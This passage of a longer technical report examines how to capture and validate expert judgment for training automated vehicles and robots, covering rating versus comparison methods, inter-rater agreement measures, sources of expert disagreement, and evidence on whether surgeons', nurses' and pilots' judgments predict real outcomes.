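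The scale rates the aircraft rather than the pilot's flying. Developers could adapt it for automated vehicles by asking a safety driver how much attention and correction a truck needed on a given stretch of road. The ratings would capture some of the unease that drivers feel when they don't take over.

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) aimed to capture how fast-jet pilots judge good handling. Their method learns from comparisons between pairs of simulated flights, but it stores the reward as a *reward tree* instead of a neural network. A reward tree is a decision tree that ends in rewards rather than actions. For example, one branch might give a low reward whenever the jet is close to the ground and descending fast.

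A pilot could read such a tree and object to a branch that makes no sense, which is impossible with the millions of numbers in a neural network. A readable reward is also easier to check for the kind of loophole a formula like Waymo's can contain. In the experiments, the trees did about as well as neural networks.

Despite the title, a simulated expert, not a pilot, made the comparisons in those experiments. It is much less certain that a reward tree could represent what a fast-jet pilot knows, because the tree can only use quantities that the developers thought to measure.

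### Ratings or comparisons

Waymo asks raters for scores, while Bewley and colleagues ask them which of two flights is better. Scores contain more information than comparisons. If a rater gives three paths 10, 7 and 4 points, a developer can derive all three comparisons and also learn that the first path is good enough to use, which comparisons alone cannot show. Scores are also quicker to collect for a large set, since 12 paths need 12 scores but make 66 possible pairs.

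Raters use scoring scales differently. A strict driver might give two merges 7 and 5, while a lenient one gives the same merges 9 and 7. Both drivers prefer the first merge, but if a developer pools their scores, the strict driver's 7 for the better merge looks the same as the lenient driver's 7 for the worse one. A system trained on those scores would partly learn how strict each rater was. Comparisons avoid this problem because each driver only has to say which merge is better by their own standard.

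Comparisons also pick up differences too small to change a score. A driver who has given two merges 10 points each can often still choose between them side by side, sometimes without being able to explain why. This is a strong reason to use comparisons to capture tacit judgment about good performances, and to reserve scores for deciding which performances are good enough to compare.

A hospital could combine ratings and comparisons when testing a robot that helps turn patients in bed. Experienced nurses would first answer Cooper–Harper-style questions about whether the patient was safe, whether the robot avoided needless pain, and whether they would change anything. They would then compare pairs of turns that had passed. Video would not show how firmly the robot gripped, so the nurses would also need force readings. For turns already known to be safe, they could take the patient's place in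 the bed and rate what they feel.

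## How far experts agree, and what to do when they do not

If two experienced nurses watch a robot turn a patient and only one would accept the turn, a developer can't tell from their verdicts whether the robot did badly or one of the nurses made a mistake. A system trained to satisfy the first nurse may fail a test based on the second nurse's judgment. The developer therefore has to find out why the nurses disagree before using their judgments, although agreement would not prove that they were right.

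### How to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is easy to calculate, but it includes agreement by luck. Suppose two driving instructors each accept 70% of a truck's manoeuvres and give the same verdict on 80% of them. If each had accepted 70% at random, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining 42% they achieve:

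kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. McHugh explains that Cohen was concerned that raters who don't know the answer will still agree some of the time.

The same percentage agreement can give very different kappas. *PROVE* (2026), which introduces a program for judging whether robots have completed their tasks, had a second person relabel 1,000 robot runs. The two people agreed on 95.4% of them. If half of those runs were successes, kappa would be about 0.91, but if 90% were, it would be about 0.74.

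Some judgments are made on an ordered scale, such as the five levels of urgency that hospitals use to sort emergency patients. *Weighted kappa* measures agreement on such scales and counts near misses as partial agreement. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works with any number of raters.

For numerical scores, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the performances rather than from the raters. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent.

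A low intraclass correlation may only mean that the performances were alike. If real differences between merges produce a variance of 3 and the raters add a variance of 1, the correlation is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the same raters then score only excellent merges, the real variance might fall to 0.5, and the correlation would drop to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 even though the raters are just as careful. Agreement on a mix of successes and failures is therefore weak evidence that experts can agree on which of two good performances is better, which is often where tacit judgment matters most.

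The intraclass correlation also has several versions. If one rater is always two points stricter than the others, the version that measures absolute agreement counts that gap as error, while the version that measures consistency does not. The two versions can give very different results. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, two raters scored 10 videos of robotic surgery exercises. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.95, so the raters put the videos in almost the same order, but one scored 2.1 points higher on average.

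Researchers can report the figure for a single rater, r, or for the average of k raters, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

### Surgeons, pilots and nurses

Surgeons agree well on short, clearly defined actions. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, four surgeons rated 949 clip applications from 242 gallbladder operations. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.79.

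Agreement was lower when raters had to judge how well a surgeon had exposed the anatomy before cutting. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, 19 surgeons and 31 trainee surgeons scored 283 videos of gallbladder surgery, with one surgeon and one trainee scoring each. The intraclass correlation for the average of the two raters' scores was 0.63 overall and 0.51 for how well the operator had cleared the tissue around the duct and artery. By the formula above, one rater's scores would have a reliability of only about 0.46 and 0.34. The trainees' inexperience may explain some of the disagreement.

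Pilots who grade other pilots also disagree a good deal, although airlines in a US training programme must train their instructors to grade crews and periodically recalibrate their grading, according to American Institutes for Research's *Gold Standards Training*. Halldale's *Are Your Instructors Aligned?*, an interview with Frank Steiner of the company conavitra, describes a test in which instructors watched a film of a pilot who needed further training, and only 67.7% noticed the need. Halldale's *EATS Data* gives the number of ratings as 2,662. If all the instructors judged the same film, two picked at random would have agreed only about 56% of the time.

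Rater training doesn't always help. When ten check instructors at a pilot school took a calibration course, the results were mixed, although the researchers had expected every measure of agreement and accuracy to improve.

Some of the best data on agreement come from triage nurses, who decide how urgently emergency patients need care. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses from four Swiss hospitals classified 30 written cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 overall and 0.78 to 0.84 within individual hospitals, so local habits explain little of the disagreement.

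A written case gives every nurse the same facts but doesn't show how the patient looks. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*, Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013) had two nurses in a Danish emergency department assess the same 146 patients at the same time, without knowing each other's rating. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60. Live patients may be harder to agree on than written cases, but the choice of measure could also explain the lower figure. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, ten Saudi nurses supplied 1,600 ratings. On those same ratings, agreement between senior and junior nurses was 0.63 without credit for near misses and 0.77 with it.

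### Driving scenes and robot videos

How far people agree about driving depends on what they are judging. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) compared two people's judgments of road scenes. Kappa was 0.93 for the presence of a stop sign, 0.69 for traffic density, and 0.33 for visibility at a junction. An experienced driver approaching the junction would have to judge all three, and the raters agreed least on visibility, which most affects how fast to go.

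Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT-Drive*, asked what a car should do about an unexpected object ahead. They used an image generator to add objects such as dogs, potholes and plastic bags to photographs of real roads. For each of 1,768 images, three reviewers separately listed every acceptable combination of speed and steering, such as slowing down and moving slightly left. All three gave identical lists for 78.5% of the images, and Krippendorff's alpha, with credit for overlapping lists, was 0.83. For road hazards such as potholes and oil spills, alpha was 0.69 because the reviewers differed over whether to stop, steer round the hazard or continue cautiously. The reviewers' shared guide and the candidate actions that software had proposed for each kind of object may have raised agreement.

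Experts can agree very closely when they score videos of robots. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored recordings of robot arms from 1 to 10 for success, smoothness, collisions and efficiency. The intraclass correlation was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. But the recordings included many failures, and the experts were told whether each attempt had succeeded, so much of their agreement may be about success. They might agree less about which of two successful attempts was better.

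Other datasets publish figures that are easy to mistake for rater agreement:

- In *DriveDNA* (2026), a person checked 240 driving-style labels and agreed with 93% of those they could judge. The figure was 100% for slowing before a bend but 84% for keeping a large gap to the car ahead. It measures whether the labels look right to one auditor.
- In *RoboGrade* (2026), human reviewers left an AI model's labels unchanged for 90% of the robot runs they audited. People who are shown a proposed label may also be inclined to accept it.
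- In *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator repeated some of their own work at least a day later and chose the same video frame for 22 of 24 landmarks. Another annotator might have chosen different frames.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) has no agreement figure for its test labels, because the main author alone chose the better path in all 1,166 test pairs. Waymo's WOD-E2E also publishes no agreement figure. *BEAKER* (2026), a test for robots in chemistry laboratories, reports agreement on where to touch objects and how to move them, but gives no combined figure for its nine other types of question.

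Without such figures, developers cannot tell how much a system could still improve. The program in *PROVE* matched the reference labels 96.8% of the time, slightly more often than the second person did on the runs they relabelled. Any further gain might come from learning the first annotator's habits. The automatic evaluator in *Eval-Actions* still had room to improve. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' average, while an individual expert's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the other experts'.

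### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from *slips and inconsistency*, as when an expert gets tired, misreads a clip, or would answer differently on another day. When the Saudi nurses' ratings were compared with their own earlier ones, kappa was 0.87, higher than their agreement with each other but not perfect. In *Development of a new valid and reliable microsurgical skill assessment scale*, 14 eye surgeons rated the same suturing videos twice, three months apart, and the intraclass correlation between their two sets of ratings was above 0.8 for every step.

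Experts may also have different information. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated clips of simulated robots, including an arm that had to touch a person with a tool. They scored the arm higher than the simulator did, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool had made contact.

People may apply different standards even when they have the same information. The same raters scored walking robots lower than the simulator did, because the simulator rewarded staying upright and moving forward even when the result didn't look like walking. In *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, one video reviewer gave surgeons an average of 4.26 on a general skill scale and another gave them 3.75. The two reviewers' scores on a checklist written for that operation did not differ significantly,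 which suggests that specific criteria leave less room for reviewers to apply their own standards.

Finally, there may be *several equally good ways* to do the job. If a dog is standing in the middle of the lane, Tang and colleagues accept passing it on either side. Two drivers who choose different sides don't really disagree, but a form that allows only one answer will make it look as if they do.

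Developers can separate these causes by asking again in different ways:

| Cause | Ask the same expert again later | Give all the experts the same information | Ask about the other expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answer often changes | Little effect | Expert withdraws their own answer |
| Different information | Answer stays the same | Answers move closer | Depends on the missing fact |
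| Different standards | Answer stays the same | Answers still differ | Expert rejects it |
| Equally good ways | Answer may change | Answers still differ | Expert accepts both |

Repeated clips should be shown weeks later, mixed in with new ones, so that experts don't recognise them. For numerical scores, *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient. If consistency is clearly higher, some raters are systematically stricter than others.

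Discussion is needed to learn why experts gave the answers they did. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots graded other pilots' performance, and the grades from examiners, captains and first officers varied considerably. Eighteen pilots then worked in pairs and explained their thinking aloud, and they had good reasons for their different grades. A developer who treated the variation as noise would have missed those reasons. Experts should record their own verdicts before any discussion, because otherwise a confident senior colleague may settle the matter before the others have given their views.

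### When the average is the worst answer

Averaging is a good way to reduce the effect of raters' slips. If one rater's scores of the gallbladder videos have a reliability of 0.46, the average of five similar raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.81. But the average of several good actions can be a very bad action.

Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of the lane. Half the experts swerve 1.5 metres to the left and half swerve the same distance to the right. The average of their paths goes straight into the obstacle.

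A common form of imitation learning produces this result because it trains the policy to minimise the squared distance between its action and the expert's. Going straight is 1.5 metres from every expert's action, so the average squared error is 1.5² = 2.25. Swerving left matches half the experts perfectly but is 3 metres from the rest, so its average squared error is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. The policy therefore learns to go straight and collide, and more data from the same experts would not change this.

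Comparisons are safer here. Whether experts prefer to swerve left or right, they would rank either swerve above hitting the obstacle. A reward learned from their comparisons would score the two swerves equally and the collision far lower, if the developer includes the straight path among the options.

Averaged scores hide disagreement. If half the experts give a merge 10 and half give it 4, it averages 7, the same as a merge that every expert gives a 7. Developers should keep each expert's score as well as the average.

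### Working out whom to believe

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the right answers and each rater's reliability together. A developer with accept-or-reject verdicts on thousands of merges would use it like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each merge as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each driver accepts bad merges and rejects good ones, judged by the provisional answers.
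3. Recalculate the answers, giving reliable drivers more weight, and repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

Suppose good and bad merges are equally common. Two drivers who are right 60% of the time accept a merge, and a third who is right 95% of the time rejects it. If the merge is good, the probability of these verdicts is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is bad, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability that the merge is bad is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%, even though two of the three drivers accepted it.

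The method suits disagreements caused by slips, because it assumes that each merge has one right answer and that drivers make mistakes independently. If 70 drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 30 on the right, it may rate the 30 as unreliable even if both sides are acceptable. It can also go wrong when most raters miss the same thing. If a few truck drivers notice that a manoeuvre would shift the load and a large group of car drivers do not, the truck drivers could be rated as unreliable. Including some merges with known outcomes would help reveal when the majority is wrong.

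For numerical grades, *Pilot Instructor Rater Training* describes a model that separately estimates how strict each instructor is, how hard each item on the grade sheet is, and how well each crew flew. An airline could use the model to adjust a strict instructor's grades or to decide who needs training. The model can show that one instructor is stricter than the rest, but it can't determine whose standard is right.

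### Keeping several answers

Tang and colleagues store a set of acceptable actions for each image, usually one or two, and a driving model passes if its answer is in the set. This suits obstacles that a car can pass on either side, because the set can include both swerves without including the path between them. Waymo's three rated paths can have a similar effect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a plan to drive fast through the space between staying in the lane and changing lanes received the lowest possible score.

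The sets still need careful checking. Accepting every action that any reviewer listed would include one person's mistakes, while accepting only those that all three listed could exclude good actions that one of them forgot. Tang and colleagues therefore discussed each disputed action. Accepting any answer in a set also makes a test easier to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer for 83% of the benchmark's images, but this doesn't show that it agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other, because the model needed only an acceptable answer, while the reviewers had to produce identical lists to count as agreeing.

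A simpler approach is to discard the difficult cases. Song and colleagues removed pairs of paths that were too ambiguous to judge, but *DriveJudge* (2026) found many more ambiguous pairs among those that remained. In one pair, both paths were safe and differed only in whether the car crept forward or stayed still. One person's clear preference can look like a tie to others. Discarding such pairs makes a test less noisy but also removes evidence about which differences don't matter. A "both are fine" button would keep that evidence.

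### Separate rewards for separate groups

Where experts have different standards, developers can learn a separate reward for each group. Suppose half the experts prefer prompt merges and half prefer to wait for a bigger gap, and each expert follows their group's preference 95% of the time:

P(prompt merge preferred) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

A single Bradley–Terry reward would rate the two merges as equally good, just as it would if no expert had a preference. The developer can detect the groups only by knowing who gave each verdict. Here, an expert asked about two similar pairs would make the same kind of choice both times in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for an expert with no preference. The dataset therefore needs an anonymous identifier for each expert and several judgments from each.

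The developer then has to decide whose reward to use. Individual taste may be a good guide in a private car, but a truck shares the road with people who never chose its driving style. One option is to pick the manoeuvre that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. But comparisons alone don't fix the zero point or scale of a reward, so a reward of 7 for one group may not mean the same as a 7 for the other. Developers would also need both groups to say which merges they find acceptable.

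Separate rewards can also preserve a bad habit. If one group of drivers regularly follows too closely, its reward will favour doing so. With only a handful of experts, a few mistakes can look like a separate group's standard.

### Panels

A panel can often resolve slips and missing information in a few minutes. In *Effect of problem-based learning on severity classification agreement by triage nurses*, Korean nurses met to discuss cases. Their agreement with a set of reference nurses, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.69 and 0.67 in two checks before the meetings, and 0.82 and 0.83 in two checks a year later. The nurses may have learned the reference group's standard, and other changes during the year may also have contributed.

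A panel's final answer can hide how difficult a case was. Tang and colleagues' reviewers had to settle disagreements over 380 of the 1,768 images, and a test that published only the agreed lists would not show which ones. Developers should keep the original verdicts beside the final one. They should also give a sample of cases to a second panel, because if the two panels reach different answers, agreement within a panel is not enough to show that its answer is correct.

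Researchers have rarely compared these remedies on the same data. Liu and colleagues come close by training their automatic evaluator in two ways. One version learned the average of ten experts' scores, and its rank correlation with those scores was 0.81. The other learned a formula based on measurements such as smoothness and time, with weights chosen to match experts' rankings, and reached 0.84. But the evaluator also received data about the robot's motion, which makes a motion-based formula easier to predict, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the formula captures more of the experts' judgment.

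### Slowing down or asking

A system can also learn to predict where experts would disagree, and slow down or ask for help there. Kelly and colleagues' car used a similar warning, based on disagreement among neural networks rather than people. When Tang and colleagues' reviewers settled their disputes, they sometimes added a more cautious action to the list, so people who disagree about what to do next can often accept slowing down.

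Braking or asking a person whenever experts disagree isn't always safe, though. The reviewers also disagreed on 16% of the harmless objects, such as plastic bags and shadows, and a truck that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. Asking also takes time. A hospital robot can usually pause while a nurse decides, but a truck at 90 km/h covers 50 metres in two seconds.

Developers could ask raters how sure they are, which takes almost no effort. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings differed from the simulator's score by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by about 0.19 when the raters were highly confident. Confidence is therefore only a weak guide to which ratings to trust.

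The system should respond to disagreement about whether an action is acceptable, not about which action each expert would choose. Otherwise it would hesitate at every obstacle it could pass on either side, when it only needs to pick a side and keep to it.

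## Whether expert judgment predicts real outcomes

Experts can agree completely and still be wrong. Suppose every instructor at a haulage company believes that a loaded truck needs a two-second gap on a wet road, when it needs four. Their ratings will match, a reward learned from them will reproduce the belief, and a truck trained on that reward will follow too closely. More ratings from the same instructors would not reveal the mistake, so the developer has to compare the ratings with what happens on the road.

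### Surgeons who rated their peers

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from weight-loss surgery. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) used one video from each of 20 Michigan surgeons performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, scored the technique in each video from 1 to 5. The study compared these scores with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for differences in the patients' own risks.

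| Outcome | Best-rated quarter of surgeons | Worst-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Operating time | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |

This is strong evidence that surgeons can see something in a colleague's technique that matters to patients. But each quartile contained only five surgeons, so one or two people could account for much of the gap. The scores also rate surgeons rather than individual operations, so the study does not show that a rater could watch two operations by the same surgeon and tell which patient would do worse. A reward used to train a robot has to distinguish between individual attempts in this way.

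The best-rated surgeons also had more practice, doing about 157 bypasses a year compared with 53 for the worst-rated, according to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*. Practice may have improved their technique, or busier hospitals may have provided better aftercare. The ratings would predict complications in either case. But if aftercare explains the difference, a robot that learned to move like the best-rated surgeons would not make its patients safer.

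### Where video ratings stop predicting

Several later studies support the link. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study of 61 keyhole stomach operations in which the odds of a major complication were about 6.5 times as high when the skill score was low. This estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 26. A review, *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, lists a study of 171 bowel operations in which 8.7% of patients had complications when the surgeon's videos passed an assessment, compared with 25% when the videos failed.

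The link between ratings and outcomes may not carry over to a different operation, however. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler weight-loss operation. The complication rate was 5.7% for surgeons rated in the top quarter and 5.5% for those in the bottom quarter. The link also depends on which outcome is measured. The review of video-based tools lists a study of 3,631 bypass patients in which the best-rated surgeons' patients did no better than the worst-rated surgeons' patients on weight loss, related illnesses or satisfaction. Diabetes cleared up slightly less often in the best-rated surgeons' patients, in 73% of cases compared with 79%.

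In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) studied 164 complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach and pancreas. At least two trained surgeons scored the skill shown in a video of each operation on a scale from 5 to 25. About half the patients had complications, but the scores did not predict which patients would have them.

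The scores were unlikely to predict complications because they barely varied (mean 19.9, standard deviation 0.86). The analysis also held operating time constant. Operations with lower scores tended to take longer, and each extra hour raised the odds of a complication by about 52%. If poor technique harms patients partly by prolonging surgery, the analysis removed that part of its effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that technique doesn't matter, but better evidence that a general skill score is a poor way to choose between competent surgeons. A developer using such a score to compare two good robots would have the same problem.

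Automated scoring has had mixed results. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing relationships between suturing sub-skills to improve automatic suturing assessment*, trained a program to score six suturing skills from recordings of surgeons in a virtual-reality simulator. They compared its scores with whether the same surgeons' real patients had regained bladder control three months after prostate surgery. Four of the program's six scores were associated with recovery, compared with one of the six human ratings. But for one of those four, the smoothness of needle driving, patients of higher-scoring surgeons recovered less often.

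The program and the human raters predicted recovery equally well once the researchers included details such as the patient's age. Either set of predictions would rank a patient who recovered above one who did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The patient details may account for some of the improvement over guessing.

Few AI programs for assessing or teaching surgical skill have been tested on real operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* found 37 studies of such programs, of which only about five used real operations and three checked their results at other centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that equipment and camera angle can distort automated scores. If a hospital with excellent surgeons also has newer cameras, a program could learn to give higher scores for better picture quality.

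### Nurses' worry

Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team simply because they are worried about a patient. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four American hospital wards recorded that worry by scoring each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and whenever their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

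The false alarm rate depends on what counts as a real deterioration. Nurses identified 492 possible cases, and three reviewers examined the records of each without knowing the nurse's score. At least two of the three confirmed 77% of the cases, so 23% were false alarms by this standard, which itself relies on expert judgment. The confirmation rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the others.

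Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours is a more objective outcome. The usual risk was 0.15% per patient-day. It rose to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, about 17 times as high, and to 5.8% after a score of 4. The scores ranked a patient who would need a transfer above one who would not at least 92% of the time. But there were only 76 transfers in the whole study, so about 97 of every 100 scores of 3 or 4 were false alarms by this standard. A nurse's worry therefore justifies having an AI system call a doctor, but not having it move the patient to intensive care automatically.

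The nurses' actions also affected the outcome. They called a doctor or another clinician after 98% of increases to a score of 4. If prompt treatment prevented a transfer, a justified worry would look like a false alarm. A call could also lead to a transfer that would not otherwise have happened, which would make the worry look more accurate than it was.

The study did not test how much predictive accuracy the nurses' worry adds to vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. The nurses could see those signs, so their scores partly reflect them. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that worry was more accurate than most published warning scores based on patient records, but those scores came from studies of other patients. They also cite a Dutch study in which a nurse-worry checklist improved on criteria based on vital signs, though that study left out medical wards.

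An earlier review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described being worried before vital signs changed. All its evidence was retrospective, so some nurses may have remembered their worry because the patient later got worse. More recently, *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that a worry checklist could help identify surgical patients with complications even when the patients wore wireless monitors.

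Researchers also mean different things by worry, so *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 22 articles used the idea. To find out what worry adds, a developer should predict outcomes from vital signs alone and from vital signs and worry together, then compare the two sets of predictions on the same patients, all held back from training.

### When to trust an intuition

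Developers often lack outcome data and then need another way to decide which judgments to trust. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied its successes in fire commanders. They agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree.

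People can be confident in their judgments even when those judgments don't predict outcomes. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident in them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

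A trucker's sense of how a truck will brake meets both conditions, because the physics is regular and the driver feels within seconds whether the truck is slowing as expected. The driver gets much less feedback about crash risk. Suppose a habit of merging into small gaps causes one crash in every 2 million merges, compared with one in 10 million for a safer style. Over a career of 300,000 merges, about 86% of drivers with the risky habit would never have such a crash, so most would have good reason to feel that the habit was safe. Developers can therefore trust a veteran's sense of how a loaded truck will stop more than the same driver's sense of how small a gap is acceptable.

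Nurses' concern about a patient also has a fairly regular basis, because illnesses such as infections tend to produce early signs. Kahneman and Klein think experienced children's nurses have seen enough sick infants to recognise these signs. Feedback is less reliable, since a nurse's shift may end before the outcome is clear, and treatment may hide what would have happened without it. Hospitals could improve feedback by telling nurses what happened to the patients they worried about.

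A pilot who faces a rare failure may never have met it before, even though the aircraft still obeys regular laws. Kahneman and Klein give the similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure had suffered unexpected damage. They regard the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as part of real expertise. A pilot's sense that something is wrong may therefore deserve more trust than their first idea of what to do about it. Simulators can supply the missing practice if they reproduce the failure accurately.

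### Models that beat the judges they copy

A statistical model built to copy an expert's judgments can predict outcomes better than the expert does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, who used personality test results to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg modeled each psychologist by finding the weights for the 11 test scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to find the weights.

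For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model of the psychologist matched the real diagnoses more closely than the psychologist did. The table gives correlations with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
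| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weights fitted to the real diagnoses | 0.46 |

A standard formula explains why the models won:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G × Re

Re is the accuracy of the best possible weights, and G is how closely predictions from the judge's weights match predictions from the best ones. Rs is how consistently the judge's ratings follow their own weights. C measures whether the judge's departures from their own weights reflect real insight.

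On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The first part of the typical psychologist's accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, which is about 0.07 lower than the model's because of inconsistency. The second part, which comes from insight, adds only about 0.05.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a similar effect in university admissions. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that a model of one admissions committee predicted faculty's later ratings of students better than the committee did, by 0.06. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and that of their models was 0.64.

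The advantage is smaller over experts, whose judgment developers most want to capture. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the gain over experts could be due to chance. Karelaia and Hogarth also found a smaller gain when judges had to find the cues themselves, as a bedside nurse constantly does, instead of reading them from a list.

A model predicts worse than the expert when it leaves out something the expert uses. In 10 of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks, the model did no better than the judges. In one of these, predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, experienced managers beat their models by 0.08.

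Rare cues are especially easy for a model to miss. Suppose a truck driver backs off after noticing a loose ladder on the van ahead, and this kind of cue appears once in 10,000 merges. A set of 5,000 recorded merges has about a 61% chance of containing no example. The model could then perform better than the driver on average and still hit the ladder when it falls.

### What a learned reward inherits

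A reward learned from experts' ratings is also a model of judges, so with enough data it can filter out their inconsistency, much as the models trained to copy pilots flew more smoothly than the pilots themselves. When Goldberg fitted the 11 weights to only 33 patients, the models beat the psychologists in just 62% of comparisons on new patients. A neural network has far more weights and can memorise experts' slips if it has too few ratings.

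Filtering does not remove a mistake that the experts share. If b is the error they have in common and s is the typical size of their individual errors, the expected squared error of the average of n experts is:

b² + s²/n

Suppose the haulage instructors' estimates of a safe gap are two seconds too short on average, and typically vary around that average by one second. Averaging a hundred instructors' estimates would only reduce the expected squared error from 5 (4 + 1) to 4.01, because it wouldn't remove the error they share. Reinforcement learning could make the consequences worse, because a policy that maximises a reward learned from the instructors' judgments would keep to the short gap, while individual instructors sometimes leave a longer one by accident.

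Outcomes can correct a shared mistake, and Goldberg's results suggest that they are worth a great deal. Modelling a typical psychologist raised accuracy by 0.03, while fitting the weights to real diagnoses gave 0.18 more than the psychologist achieved. RECAP's success labels are a simple form of outcome data. For a truck, a developer could record whether a merge forced anyone to brake hard in the next ten seconds, train a model to predict this, and combine its prediction with the experts' score:

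reward = expert score − λ × predicted chance of hard braking

The developer chooses λ, the number of points subtracted from a merge's rating if it is certain to cause hard braking. Suppose λ is 50. A merge that experts score at 9, with a 4% chance of causing hard braking, gets 9 − (50 × 0.04) = 7. A merge they score at 8, with a 1% chance, gets 8 − (50 × 0.01) = 7.5 and becomes the better choice. The experts' score still reflects qualities missing from the braking record, such as how comfortable the merge felt.

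Checking expert judgment against outcomes works only if the outcome is frequent enough to learn from. In the Michigan study, the complication rates were 5.2% and 14.5%. A new study would need about 160 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5,500 in each group to detect the difference in deaths. Serious truck crashes are also rare, so developers will have to rely more on expert judgment there. They can still check that judgment against near misses and hard braking, as long as they also check that fewer of these means fewer crashes.
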